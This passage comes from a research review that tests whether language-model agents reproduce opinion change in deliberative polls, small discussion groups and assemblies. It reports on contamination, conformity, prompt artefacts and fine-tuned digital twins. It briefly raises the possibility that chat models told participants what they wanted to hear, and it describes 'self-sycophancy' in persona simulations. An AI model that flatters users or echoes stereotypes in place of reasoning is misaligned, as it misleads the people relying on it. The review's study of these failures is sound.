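All six models have learned what the panel recommended, so the agents could have copied it. They evidently did not, because in the ordinary discussions every model ended with a majority for halting. To check further, Jang and colleagues disguised the case by renaming the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2", removing the date from the question and replacing the names of nearby places. This moved no model more than 2 points closer to the panel, and it moved three further away: GPT-6-sol by 7 points, Claude Haiku by 17 and GPT-6-luna by 26.

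Jang and colleagues conclude that knowing the outcome does not explain the mismatch, and that seems right. But some of these simulations might have been even worse without contamination. If memory of the case had been raising the agents' support for resuming, removing the name should have lowered it. In five of the six models it did, by 4 to 26 points, before the agents had read the summaries.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. A real plant's name brings to mind its location, age and politics as well as the panel's verdict, and removing the date also changes the question. The disguised summaries also kept Fukushima, the Gyeongju earthquake and the exact figures for cost and completion, so a model could perhaps still have recognized the case. A poll held after the models' training data ended would be a cleaner test than any change of names.

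The replay put the models at a disadvantage in some respects. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, the working that a model can write out before it answers, so the results don't show how the models would do if they first worked through the arguments. The simulated discussion was also far thinner than the real three-day session. Repeating the survey changed 5 to 30 percent of the answers, depending on the model, even at the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable. Jang and colleagues also lacked individual records from the later waves, so they could not tell whether the agents who changed sides represented people who had changed sides.

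A better simulation might overcome some of these limits. But lengthening the thin discussion would not be enough on its own, because the starting opinions were already wrong.

### What happened in Dallas

The American test depends on what delegates to America in One Room experienced. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event, which ran from Thursday 19 to Sunday 22 September 2019. Delegates discussed 47 proposals in five areas: immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Each area had small-group discussions and a plenary session with experts. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, for a total of about 15 hours if each area had one small-group session and one plenary.

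The small groups averaged about 13 people, and each stayed together all weekend so its members could get to know one another. Each group agreed on questions for the experts and could send other questions to neutral fact-checkers, who replied during the event. Nobody called for a vote or a show of hands, because the organizers wanted people to form their own judgments without pressure to go along with the group.

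According to Fishkin and colleagues, the control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaire but did not receive the briefing materials or take part in discussions. Participedia's account, in which both groups got the materials, appears to be mistaken. If so, the difference between the groups includes the effect of reading the materials.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized between the parties. The control group barely changed its views on these, but many delegates changed theirs. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, while Democratic opposition rose from 58 to 75 percent. The delegates' share of correct answers on seven factual questions also rose, from 46 to 60 percent, while the control group's rose by one point, according to the organizers' executive summary.

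### Five models and a briefing

Wali and Tayyab wanted to know whether personas change their answers as these delegates did. They ran GPT-5.1 with 526 personas on 72 questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 526 personas on 20 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 answered the same number of questions with 100 personas each. Every answer had to be a whole number from 0 to 10.

Wali and Tayyab's main result concerns five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the opposing party. On four of them, a higher score means more hostility. They sorted the models' shifts into four classes. A match has the same direction as the human shift and a similar size, an overshoot has the same direction but is too large, a reversal goes the opposite way, and rigidity is hardly any change.

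| | Average shift on the five statements | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | rigidity |

No model matched the human shift. GPT-5.1's reversal appeared among Democratic, Republican and independent personas, with average shifts of +0.37, +0.41 and +0.69. Wali and Tayyab describe the overshoots as five to seven times the human shift, and warn that a ministry relying on such a model would greatly overestimate the effect of a briefing.

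The size of the overshoot depends on a questionable average of five statements. The fifth says that those people have good reasons but there are better ones on the other side. Agreeing with it more means becoming less hostile, yet the average treats it like the other four. The separate results for each statement, published for two of the models, show how much this matters.

| Statement about "those people" | Delegates | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
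|---|---|---|---|
| They just don't know enough | 5.97 → 5.96 | 4.75 → 6.03 | 6.22 → 5.03 |
| They believe some untrue things | 7.67 → 7.37 | 4.47 → 4.93 | 5.73 → 3.37 |
| They are not thinking clearly | 6.03 → 4.61 | 5.54 → 5.71 | 6.87 → 3.63 |
| They have good reasons | 5.02 → 6.02 | 7.59 → 7.51 | 5.54 → 5.43 |
| They look out for their own interests | 7.52 → 7.17 | 7.16 → 7.83 | 7.69 → 7.82 |

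The delegates became a full point more charitable on the fourth row. In the published average, this cancels about half of the fall in hostility on the other rows. Reversing the sign of that item changes the human shift from −0.21 to −0.62, Gemini's from −1.36 to −1.31 and GPT-5.1's from +0.50 to +0.53. GPT-5.1 still moves in the opposite direction from the delegates, but Gemini's shift falls from about 6.5 times the human shift to about 2 times. The ratios for Claude and Llama would also be near 2 if their answers to this item moved as little as Gemini's did.

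The table also shows why a change is hard to interpret when the starting point is wrong. On the first statement, GPT-5.1's personas rose by 1.28 points while the delegates stayed still, which counts as a reversal. But the personas had started more than a point too low, and their final score of 6.03 almost exactly matched the delegates'. Wali and Tayyab argue that subtracting the first answer from the second removes the problem of wrong starting opinions, but a persona that starts too low may still have to rise to reach the right answer. In the Shin-Kori replay, DeepSeek had the opposite result, with the right change but the wrong final opinion.

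Neither of these two models beats a forecast of no change, which misses the delegates' final averages by 0.62 points per statement. Adding GPT-5.1's shift to the delegates' starting averages gives an error of 1.15 points, and adding Gemini's gives 1.34. GPT-5.1 is therefore slightly more accurate than Gemini, even though its kind of failure is supposedly worse.

### Reading is not deliberating

The personas in the main test only read a briefing, while the delegates also deliberated for a weekend. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the two treatments were not equivalent and that this may explain some of the divergence. The difference may matter a great deal, because Fishkin and colleagues report that earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately found little or no opinion change among people who only received information.

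If so, a persona that only reads should probably be compared with a human shift close to zero. DeepSeek V3's +0.02 would then be the closest to correct rather than a sign of rigidity, and the three models classed as overshooting would be further off than they appear. GPT-5.1's increase in hostility would still be hard to defend as realistic. Fishkin and colleagues cite research suggesting that information alone can make partisans hold their views more firmly, but Wali and Tayyab cite a study of 52 issues and more than 10,000 people that found almost no sign of this.

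DeepSeek should not get much credit either. On these five statements, 97 percent of its answers moved by less than one point, compared with 24.5 percent of the delegates' answers. People change their ratings between surveys even when the average stays the same, but DeepSeek's personas almost never did.

An exploratory multi-agent test came closest to a discussion by inserting statements from other simulated participants between the briefing and the question. GPT-5.1 improved, reversing on one of the five statements instead of four, and its average shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17. Gemini got much worse, with its shift rising from 6.5 to 18 times the published human shift, or nearly four points on a 0-to-10 scale.

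The human figure also needs an adjustment, because −0.21 is the before-and-after change among the delegates, and Wali and Tayyab do not subtract any change in the control group. The controls hardly moved on the polarized policy questions, so the adjustment may be small. But the human shift is small too, with a 95 percent interval from −0.33 to −0.09. If the controls had become less hostile by a tenth of a point, the net human shift would be about half as large.

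### The pasta test

Wali and Tayyab also ran GPT-5.1 and Gemini with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess in place of the political briefing, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Both models shifted by −0.75 on the statements about the other party. Since GPT-5.1's reversal disappeared without the political content, Wali and Tayyab conclude that this content triggers it.

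That inference is reasonable, but the −0.75 is a problem for the rest of the study. An article about pasta contains no reason to think better of Republicans or Democrats, so apparently any long text before the question makes these models' answers less hostile. Every post-briefing answer in the main test also came after a long text. The measured shift therefore mixes the effect of the arguments with the effect of a long prompt.

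A rough correction is to treat the pasta condition as a placebo and subtract its effect. GPT-5.1's shift becomes +1.25, so its reversal is stronger than it first appeared. Gemini's becomes −0.61, less than half its original size. The subtraction assumes that the two effects add together, which may not be true. Wali and Tayyab note that they lack a baseline for how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The two models also agree to two decimal places, which is odd because they come from different companies and had different starting answers. The response data are public, so someone could check both points.

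The wording of the question also mattered. The original referred only to "those people", so personas had to guess who was meant, and the 200 independents among the 526 may not have an opposing party. Wali and Tayyab therefore ran a version that named the party and left out the independents. Gemini's shift was −0.34, compared with about −1.5 for the same Democratic and Republican personas under the original wording. GPT-5.1's reversal fell to +0.24. Naming the party removed most of Gemini's overshoot, which suggests that part of it had little to do with how partisans respond to arguments.

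When the statements were about the persona's own party, GPT-5.1's shift was −1.09 and Gemini's was +0.42. Wali and Tayyab take the contrast as support for what they call self-sycophancy, in which a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. On this account, GPT-5.1 stereotypes the persona as hostile to opponents, while Gemini stereotypes it as loyal to its own side. They note that their evidence is only about behaviour and can't identify the mechanism inside the model. There are also no human answers about the delegates' own party to compare with, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.1 overshot the human shift or Gemini reversed it.

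The models had little chance to reason because the design limited answers to ten tokens, or a few words, and GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning disabled. When Gemini wrote out its thinking first, its reversals on two of the five statements disappeared, but its shift was still 5.7 times too large by the published average.

### Policy questions, and newer models

GPT-5.1 looked better on policy, reversing on 12 of the 47 policy questions (26 percent) compared with four of the five statements about the other party. But each of those five statements shifts the rate by 20 percentage points, and the difference is not statistically significant after Wali and Tayyab correct for running many tests. They base their claim that failures concentrate on questions of identity on the pasta and named-party experiments instead.

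GPT-5.1's average shift across the 47 policy questions was also within 0.04 points of the delegates', but this is weak evidence of accuracy. The delegates became more favourable to some proposals and less favourable to others, so errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. The personas also changed their answers far less than the delegates did. About 92 percent of GPT-5.1's policy answers moved by less than two points, compared with 52 percent of the delegates'. Agreement on the refugee question, where the delegates' average fell by more than 1.5 points, would be far more informative than agreement on the overall average.

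Newer models have superseded all five that Wali and Tayyab tested in December 2025 and January 2026. By autumn 2026, Jang and colleagues were using GPT-6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1. The particular failures of GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash may not carry over to their successors, but there is little sign that newer models are generally better at simulating deliberators. GPT-4.1-mini, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, had the smallest final error in the Shin-Kori replay, and it was about as close to the public as GPT-6-sol on the eight national survey questions. In both teams' main tests, the models answered without reasoning first, so the results provide little evidence about how models perform when they reason.

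## Tests against smaller groups, assemblies and conversations with models

The agents in both poll simulations started with the wrong opinions, so it was hard to tell whether they would respond to discussion as people do. An experiment with groups of four mostly avoids this problem by giving each agent a real participant's first answer and reasons. Other researchers have studied people who talk to models, panels that judge questions with known answers, and agents that speak for users who can correct them. These studies are all relevant to simulated forums, but none compares a simulated forum with a real one on the same question.

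### Groups of four and their digital twins

For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans online and put them in groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements chosen because they divide Americans, such as "Euthanasia can be justified" or "Angels are real". After the researchers removed incomplete sessions and groups with off-topic answers, 2,788 people in 697 groups remained.

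A session took 25 to 30 minutes. Each person privately rated the statement from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree) and gave a reason. In each of three rounds, everyone wrote a short public post, like a tweet, and then chatted for four minutes with a different one of the other three members. After the third round, everyone privately rated the statement again. The software recorded every post and message, so the researchers know what each person saw before each reply.

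Chuang and colleagues then built a digital twin of each participant, an agent whose prompt contains the person's age, education, party, religion, occupation and other traits, along with their first rating, their reason for it and their first post. The twins work in two set-ups. In next-message prediction, the twin reads what the real people wrote up to some point and produces the participant's next message. The human record then continues, so a mistake in one message does not affect the next. In the full simulation, the only set-up that resembles a simulated forum, the human record stops after the first posts. From then on the twins read only what other twins have written, so mistakes can build up.

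The researchers calculate three errors, both for the private ratings and for the public posts, whose stance GPT-5-mini rates on the same six-point scale. (Its ratings agreed with human ones about 90 percent of the time.) The single-opinion error is the average distance between a twin's later opinion and the person's. The update error compares how far each twin moved with how far its human counterpart moved, which is the person-by-person test that the published Shin-Kori records did not allow. The third error concerns convergence. For each group, let

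ΔSD = SD(after) − SD(before),

where SD is the standard deviation of the four opinions. A negative value means that the group converged. The convergence error is the average absolute difference between the twins' ΔSD and the human group's.

### What fine-tuning repaired

Without extra training, the twins converged far too much. Chuang and colleagues then fine-tuned three small open models, training them further on the human conversations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 17,000 examples, each pairing what a participant had seen with what that person wrote next. They tested the fine-tuned models on 132 new groups discussing statements from the training data, and separately on 196 groups discussing 32 statements not in that data. The table gives the average ΔSD of private opinions in the full simulation.

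| | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, before fine-tuning | −0.096 | −0.345 | −0.579 | −0.476 |
| New groups, after fine-tuning | −0.096 | −0.062 | −0.080 | −0.222 |
| New topics, before fine-tuning | −0.081 | −0.468 | −0.673 | −0.624 |
| New topics, after fine-tuning | −0.081 | −0.116 | −0.298 | −0.201 |

Before fine-tuning, opinions in the simulated groups converged roughly four to eight times as much as in the human groups. Fine-tuning removed most of this excess convergence in all three models, on both familiar and new topics.

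A forecast of no change (ΔSD of zero) would miss the human average by 0.096 on the new groups and 0.081 on the new topics. None of the untrained models comes that close. After fine-tuning, Llama and Qwen beat the forecast on new groups, but only Llama beats it on new topics.

Llama's averages are good, but its errors for particular groups are large. On new groups its average ΔSD is within 0.04 of the human figure, yet its convergence error is 0.56, because some simulated groups converged too much and others too little. Some of that error is unavoidable, since the standard deviation of four ratings can change a lot when one person moves by a point. The update error fell by almost half, from 1.73 to 0.90 points on new groups and from 1.79 to 0.99 on new topics, but a twin's movement was still off by about a point on a scale whose ends are only five points apart.

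It is hard to say how good that is, because the baselines that Chuang and colleagues describe do not include a forecast that nobody moves. Its update error would equal the average distance people moved. The dataset is public, so anyone could add this forecast. The baselines do include a DeGroot model, a formula in which each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own previous opinion and their partner's. The best fit gave about 92 percent of the weight to a person's own private opinion. The formula, which produces no language, did well on convergence error in the full simulation.

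A few results did not improve. In public posts about new topics, Llama's groups had already converged about as much as people (−0.101 against −0.113), and fine-tuning moved them slightly further from the human figure, to −0.083. Mistral's convergence error on the same posts rose from 0.792 to 0.807. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because Chuang and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to use by checking its predictions on data from the test set. The "unseen" groups and topics therefore had some influence on the choice.

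The untrained twins could also get the direction of change wrong. In a subset of 39 groups, people's private ratings fell by an average of 0.36 points, while those of untrained Llama twins rose by 0.14. One participant began and ended certain that news organizations do a bad job of covering the government. The participant's untrained twin ended at the opposite extreme, praising transparency and independent fact-checkers. The fine-tuned twin's final rating matched the participant's, but its conversation was unrealistic. In the second round, the two agents repeated nearly the same sentences about Trump to each other three times.

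Chuang and colleagues trace the excess convergence partly to twins that move too far towards their first partner's opinion. Disagreement also seems to depend on reminding the twins of their initial views. When the researchers removed the first opinion and first post from the prompts of GPT-4o-mini twins, the fall in the spread of private opinions grew from 0.32 to 0.59.

The experiment also had no human control group that rated the statement twice without talking. In the 2022 Meta forum, opinions converged on nearly every question even among people who had no discussion, so some or all of the small human convergence here may have come from retaking the survey. The untrained twins still converged too much, several times as much as the people did. But a fine-tuned model could match the human figure by imitating noisy survey answers, without responding to the discussion as people do.

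These groups also differ greatly from a deliberative poll. Members had no briefing, experts or moderator, and each spent about twelve minutes chatting. The experiment is good evidence of how well models simulate brief exchanges between strangers when they are given each person's starting position. The results might be very different for a weekend event where people learn something new.

### People who talk to a model

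In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had real people chat with a model instead of deliberating in a forum. They took 65 proposals from four deliberative polls: America in One Room, two later polls in the same series (on climate and on democratic reform), and the American part of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. They asked 4,088 Americans to rate a set of related proposals from 0 to 10, chat with one of six models, and rate the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals' topic, while the control group talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Conversations on the assigned topics averaged ten minutes.

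For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift among the people who had discussed the topic with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively correlated, with p = 0.02 for the America in One Room series and p = 0.01 for the Meta forum. These p-values are the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no true association. The shifts in the control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26). The control group matters because about half of the proposals were about chatbots, and simply using one might have changed people's views of them.

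A correlation does not show that the shifts were the same size. If every conversation had moved opinion exactly a fifth as far as the poll, the correlation would be perfect. The chosen proposals also left out subjects on which the relevant facts had changed since the polls, including immigration, so the test did not include the refugee question, on which the Dallas delegates' opinions had shifted so much.

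Participants' opinions did not converge after the conversations as they had in the polls. The standard deviation of opinion rose by 0.11 points on the America in One Room questions and 0.10 on the Meta questions, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was not clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so the discussions may not have caused it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

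Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. Another possible reason is that delegates at a poll spend hours with people from the other party, while someone talking alone with a chatbot does not. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

DeliberationBench tests a model's influence on real people, and the model supplies only one side of the conversation. In a simulated forum, the model also has to supply the citizens' opinions and predict how they will change. A model could explain both sides of a wealth tax very well and still be unable to predict which listeners would come to support it.

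The results offer some indirect encouragement. If what models say about tax or climate policy moves real people in roughly the same direction as a forum does, unrealistic arguments may be less of a problem for simulated forums than unrealistic reactions from simulated listeners. But matching a poll's influence is not always the best outcome, since Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll would.

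### Judges with an answer key

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions that have correct answers, unlike opinions about a wealth tax. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One pair concerned whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one claim. Judges, either people or other models, chose a claim before and after reading the debate.

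Carro and colleagues wanted to find out whether such debates could help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In some conditions, though, the judges then deliberated with one another, a stage that resembles a very small forum. Human judges met in rooms of two to four with a neutral coordinator and talked for three to ten minutes. The model panels had three or seven members, who exchanged messages over three rounds. The researchers gave some members of each panel a true general belief about the topic and the others a false one, so that the panels started out divided.

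| Panel | Correct before deliberation | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, rooms of two to four | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, consensus required | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Deliberation added nothing for the people. Their accuracy had already risen from 52 to 63 percent when they read the debate, although that gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Among the model panels, the loss under forced consensus and the gain in the mixed panels were both significant. (The consensus row counts the panel's joint decision, and the others count individual judgments.)

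Conformity seems to explain the difference. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 percent. Correct minority judges gave up their answer 26 percent of the time, while incorrect ones adopted the correct answer only 18 percent of the time. In mixed panels of seven, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11 and 28 percent.

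This result is worrying for simulated forums, which often use one model for every member. In the Shin-Kori replay, all six agents in a room ran on the same model. If they conformed in the same way, a room's first majority could decide its final opinion regardless of the arguments. Mixing models might help, but the mixed panels also had varied demographic descriptions, so it is unclear which kind of diversity made the difference.

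The model panels did not simulate the human rooms, however. They differed in size and procedure, and no model stood in for a particular person. The models also had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how models handle these two instructions rather than how they weigh evidence. Any simulated forum has the same difficulty, because its models are prompted both to play a certain kind of citizen and to keep an open mind.

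### Agents whose users can object

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where users can see what agents say on their behalf, unlike people modelled as digital twins, who never see what their twins said. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and then joins deliberations by itself at regular intervals. In each deliberation, it writes an opinion for the user, may propose a joint statement, and ranks all the statements that agents have proposed. The platform chooses a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs. Users can edit or withdraw whatever their agents have written. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

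The agents' opinions were too alike. Low and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, a score that is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. Opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745 when the agents wrote them from their notes, and 0.649 when the agents had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Similarly, long life stories did not make the invented Koreans more accurate.

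Low and colleagues suspect that the model's output reflects its own view of a topic instead of the user's. That is plausible, but only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and users who take the time to be interviewed may already have more unusual views.

Users of Habermolt can correct their agents' opinions, but these corrections are not yet good evidence of accuracy, because so far only 8 of the 91 users whose agents run on the site have ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or they may just as easily never have looked. A better test would ask users to write their own opinion before seeing the agent's, and then compare the two. Even that would show only whether agents report their users' current views, and not how discussion would have changed them, because the users do not deliberate with one another.

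### Citizens' assemblies

No published study appears to have simulated a particular citizens' assembly and compared the simulated recommendations with the real ones, so claims that models can reproduce an assembly's conclusions lack direct evidence. The human discussions in the studies above lasted minutes, whereas an assembly meets for nearly 19 days on average.

Some scholars of deliberation argue for using simulated assemblies to complement real ones, on grounds that do not depend on prediction. A trainee facilitator could try an intervention in a simulated discussion, see how the agents respond, and then try a different one from the same point. Officials who must decide within days and have no time to convene anyone could use a simulation to list the values and trade-offs that a proposal raises. The simulation would not make the decision, because policymakers who deferred to a program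 whose workings they could not inspect would exclude the citizens an assembly is meant to involve.

GPT-4o can already invent a parent, a school counsellor and a student and write out their discussion of mental health in schools. The result is plausible but much tidier than real talk, with few interruptions or digressions. This matters even for the modest uses. A trainee who practised on agents that give way as easily as the untrained digital twins might be badly prepared for people who don't. A model's list of trade-offs is safer, because readers can judge each item for themselves, but they may not notice a perspective the model left out.

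Testing whether a simulation predicts an assembly would be harder than testing it against a poll, largely because an assembly's main result is text. Suppose an assembly makes 13 recommendations and a simulation makes 20. One reader finds that 8 of the 13 have a counterpart in the simulated list, while a stricter reader finds only 4. The simulation has predicted either 62 or 31 percent of the recommendations, and the researcher can't tell from the texts which reader is right. Vague wording raises the score, since "reduce food waste" can match almost any measure on the subject. A longer simulated list also raises it, unless the researcher counts the simulated recommendations that match nothing.

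Using a language model as the reader would save labour but would not remove the problem. Low and colleagues compared several ways of writing a group's joint statement. They showed two models a statement written with an instruction to be specific and one written without it, and asked which better represented each agent. Among cases where a model gave the same answer regardless of the order of the statements, GPT-5.4-mini preferred the specific statement 26 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 87 percent of the time. Whether a simulated assembly passes such a test could therefore depend on which model is the judge.

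An assembly has no recommendations on its first day, so there is no obvious no-change baseline either. One substitute would be a list of recommendations that a model writes in a single step from the assembly's briefing material, with no personas or discussion. If the full simulation did no better than that list, simulating the members would have added nothing. The noise ceiling is just as uncertain, because a second assembly could call different witnesses and reach different proposals. Assemblies also publish their reports, so a model may have learned the recommendations in training.

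Votes are easier to score than text. The Dutch climate assembly drafted 23 recommendations and passed 13, so a researcher with all 23 drafts could ask simulated members to vote on them and count how many results match. Predicting that every draft would pass would be right for 13 of the 23, or 57 percent. A much higher score would show that the simulation has some skill at predicting an assembly's final votes, but not that it can reproduce the months of work in which the members decided what to propose.

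## Whether simulated opinions move because of discussion

Suppose a model's agents end at about 60 percent support for any proposal, whatever anyone tells them. This simulation would look very accurate on the Shin-Kori poll, where 59.2 percent of the panel members who took a side finally supported the reactors. It would miss by 18 points on South Korea's 2011 poll about aid to the North, which ended at 78 percent. The match on the first poll would not predict accuracy on the second, because the agents reached it without responding to anything that moved the panel.

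Real models are less crude but have similar tendencies. Wali and Tayyab's personas became less hostile to the other party after reading an article about pasta, so a prompt can change answers for reasons unrelated to its arguments. To find out whether discussion moves simulated opinions, a researcher has to remove parts of the discussion and see whether the opinions still change. Jang and colleagues did this with invented Korean personas on environmental and family policy, and then with the agents they built from the Shin-Kori records.

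### Removing the other speakers

In the ordinary version, each room of six agents starts with three on each side of the question. Across the six models, 41 to 50 percent of agents had changed sides after three rounds.

In the sealed monologue, the same agents speak as often as in the discussion, but each sees only its own earlier speeches. Between 39 and 44 percent of agents still changed sides, and the rooms' final positions were nearly the same. In five of the six models, the 90 percent interval for the average difference between the two versions stayed within half an agent per room, which is too small to matter. Qwen was the exception, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.68 agents.

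The table gives GPT-6-sol's results for the seven questions on which both sides had enough personas to fill a balanced room. Each figure is the percentage choosing the first of the two options.

| Question | All personas, before discussion | After debate | After monologue | Korean public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth first | 90 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
| Penalties or voluntary effort | 43 | 42 | 33 | 54 |
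| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 97 | 99 | 100 | 70 |
| Renewable or recycling technology | 12 | 25 | 24 | 51 |
| Childcare services or better teaching | 79 | 93 | 97 | 58 |
| Tax benefits or cash for parents | 11 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Easier home loans or reserved housing | 98 | 95 | 93 | 53 |

Every room began at 50 percent, and nearly all moved towards the side that most personas had chosen when surveyed alone. The public's answers come from ordinary surveys, so they don't show what a Korean forum would have concluded. But deliberation would be very unlikely to take the public to 99 percent on one question and 1 percent on another.

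The averages understate the effect of peers. On most of these questions the monologues already end close to 0 or 100 percent, so other speakers can add little. Peers could also push one room up and another down, which would cancel out in the average. Jang and colleagues therefore compared the versions room by room and subtracted the difference between two runs of the same monologue, which is pure noise. This left a difference of 0.32 agents per room for GPT-6-sol. The other models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, and the effect was clearly above zero in five of the six.

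GPT-6-sol's personas were seriously divided only on the question about penalties, where the remaining effect was 1.2 agents out of six, or a fifth of the group. Organizers usually convene forums on questions that divide people, so the pooled figure may understate how much peers would matter in a simulation of such a forum.

Even so, peer influence did not make the Shin-Kori simulation more accurate. The final shares in the two versions differed by at most 9 points, and the monologue version ended closer to the real panel in four of the six models.

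### Asking again and starting elsewhere

Some agents change sides only because their answers are unstable. When GPT-6-sol's agents took the survey again without speaking, 16 percent of the answers changed. But these changes went in both directions and left the rooms close to an even split, whereas the agents' own speeches were enough to produce a clear majority.

The way the agents are prompted may explain this. The prompt for an agent's first speech doesn't include its private answer, so an agent that chose the rarer side has to form a view again. It probably argues for the side that the model usually gives to such a persona. The next survey prompt includes that speech, and the agent answers in line with it. The agent therefore appears to have changed its mind, although it had no record of its first opinion.

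The pattern of movement fits this account. In one set of GPT-6-sol runs, all the balanced rooms ended unanimous on three of the seven questions. On those questions, every agent that started on the rarer side switched and no others did, so exactly half the agents changed sides.

Jang and colleagues also ran rooms of six agents who all started with the same view. If discussion carries opinions from one person to another, rooms that begin unanimously in favour should end far from those that begin unanimously against. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended close together wherever they had started. On childcare, GPT-6-luna's rooms in which all six agents preferred better teaching ended with all six preferring more childcare services, although none had held that view at the start. There were at most four such rooms, and an agent can raise arguments against its own side, but ordinary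 persuasion is unlikely to explain a complete reversal.

Starting opinions mattered in some cases. On climate technology, GPT-6-luna's rooms ended with an average of 6.0 agents for renewables when they began unanimously in favor, 4.2 when they began evenly split, and 2.3 when they began unanimously against.

The rooms move toward the position the model reaches after writing several speeches in character, not the answer it gives without a persona. GPT-4.1-mini never chose easier home loans in 60 attempts without a persona, and fewer than a quarter of its personas chose them. Yet its rooms ended with about four of six agents in favour, whatever the starting mix. Researchers can measure the position a model reaches in character with a sealed monologue, but not by asking the model for its opinion.

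### Reminding agents which side they are on

Reminding agents which side they chose in the survey removes most of this movement. When Jang and colleagues added a sentence naming that side to each agent's first speaking prompt, the share of GPT-6-sol's agents who changed sides fell from 48 percent to zero. In the other models, it fell from 40–49 percent to 1–15 percent. Asking agents to argue for their side in an opening speech had much the same effect.

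An agent's own speeches seem to keep it from changing its position. In a separate run, agents opened by arguing for an assigned side, and none switched sides. When the researchers removed the speeches of one colleague on the same side from the survey prompt, there were still no switches. When they removed the agent's own speeches instead, 47 percent of agents ended on the other side.

Jang and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism. The agent may be keeping its answers consistent, the reasons it has written may persuade it, or the model may read the reminder as an instruction. Validation is difficult because the amount of opinion change depends heavily on whether the designer includes this one sentence. A designer who knew how many people had changed sides in a real forum could get closer to that number by adjusting the reminder, without making the agents any more responsive to one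 another.

Agents that can see their own earlier answers also hold on to them in debates without personas. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Each model first answered alone and could see the initial answers during the debate. At the end, 92 to 97 percent of the models' answers matched their initial ones.

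The models' expressions of agreement were much less stable. Qian gave the models a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction for each turn. Under friendly instructions, 71 to 96 percent of replies strongly agreed with the previous speaker, compared with 10 to 19 percent under hostile ones. In a further test, Qian privately instructed one model to oppose whatever its partner had just argued. The partner then expressed disagreement about three times as often, but it changed its choice in only 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction.

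Another of Qian's measurements suggests that a model's answer becomes fixed when the model states it. Some open models make available the probability they assign to each option. When the prompt contained only the question, Qwen3.8-27B assigned an average probability of 46 percent to the option it eventually chose. When the prompt also included its answer, the average was 93 percent, and further argument barely changed it. Opposition did lead the model to endorse its earlier reasons less completely.

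These results contradict the 48 percent movement in GPT-6-sol's rooms less than they seem to. Besides the visible answers, the two designs differ in who takes part. A balanced room gives half its places to agents with an answer that may be rare for that model, so many of them could drift toward the model's usual answer. Qian's models entered the debate with whatever answer they gave first. They also reasoned before replying, unlike the Korean agents.

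Peers sometimes did change a model's choice. In the two-member debates, when a model strongly agreed with a partner that had just disagreed with it, it switched options in 55 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the mix of models, though each mix had only 16 to 20 such cases. In one case, the partner had pointed out the ordinary reading of the question, which the other model had overlooked. Qian suggests that such exchanges are rare because all the models work from the same prompt and similar knowledge, and that giving them different information might make debate more useful. This idea is untested, but it is relevant to simulated forums because six agents running on one model with the same two summaries have mostly the same knowledge, unlike a nurse and an electrician at a real forum.

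### The same argument from different sources

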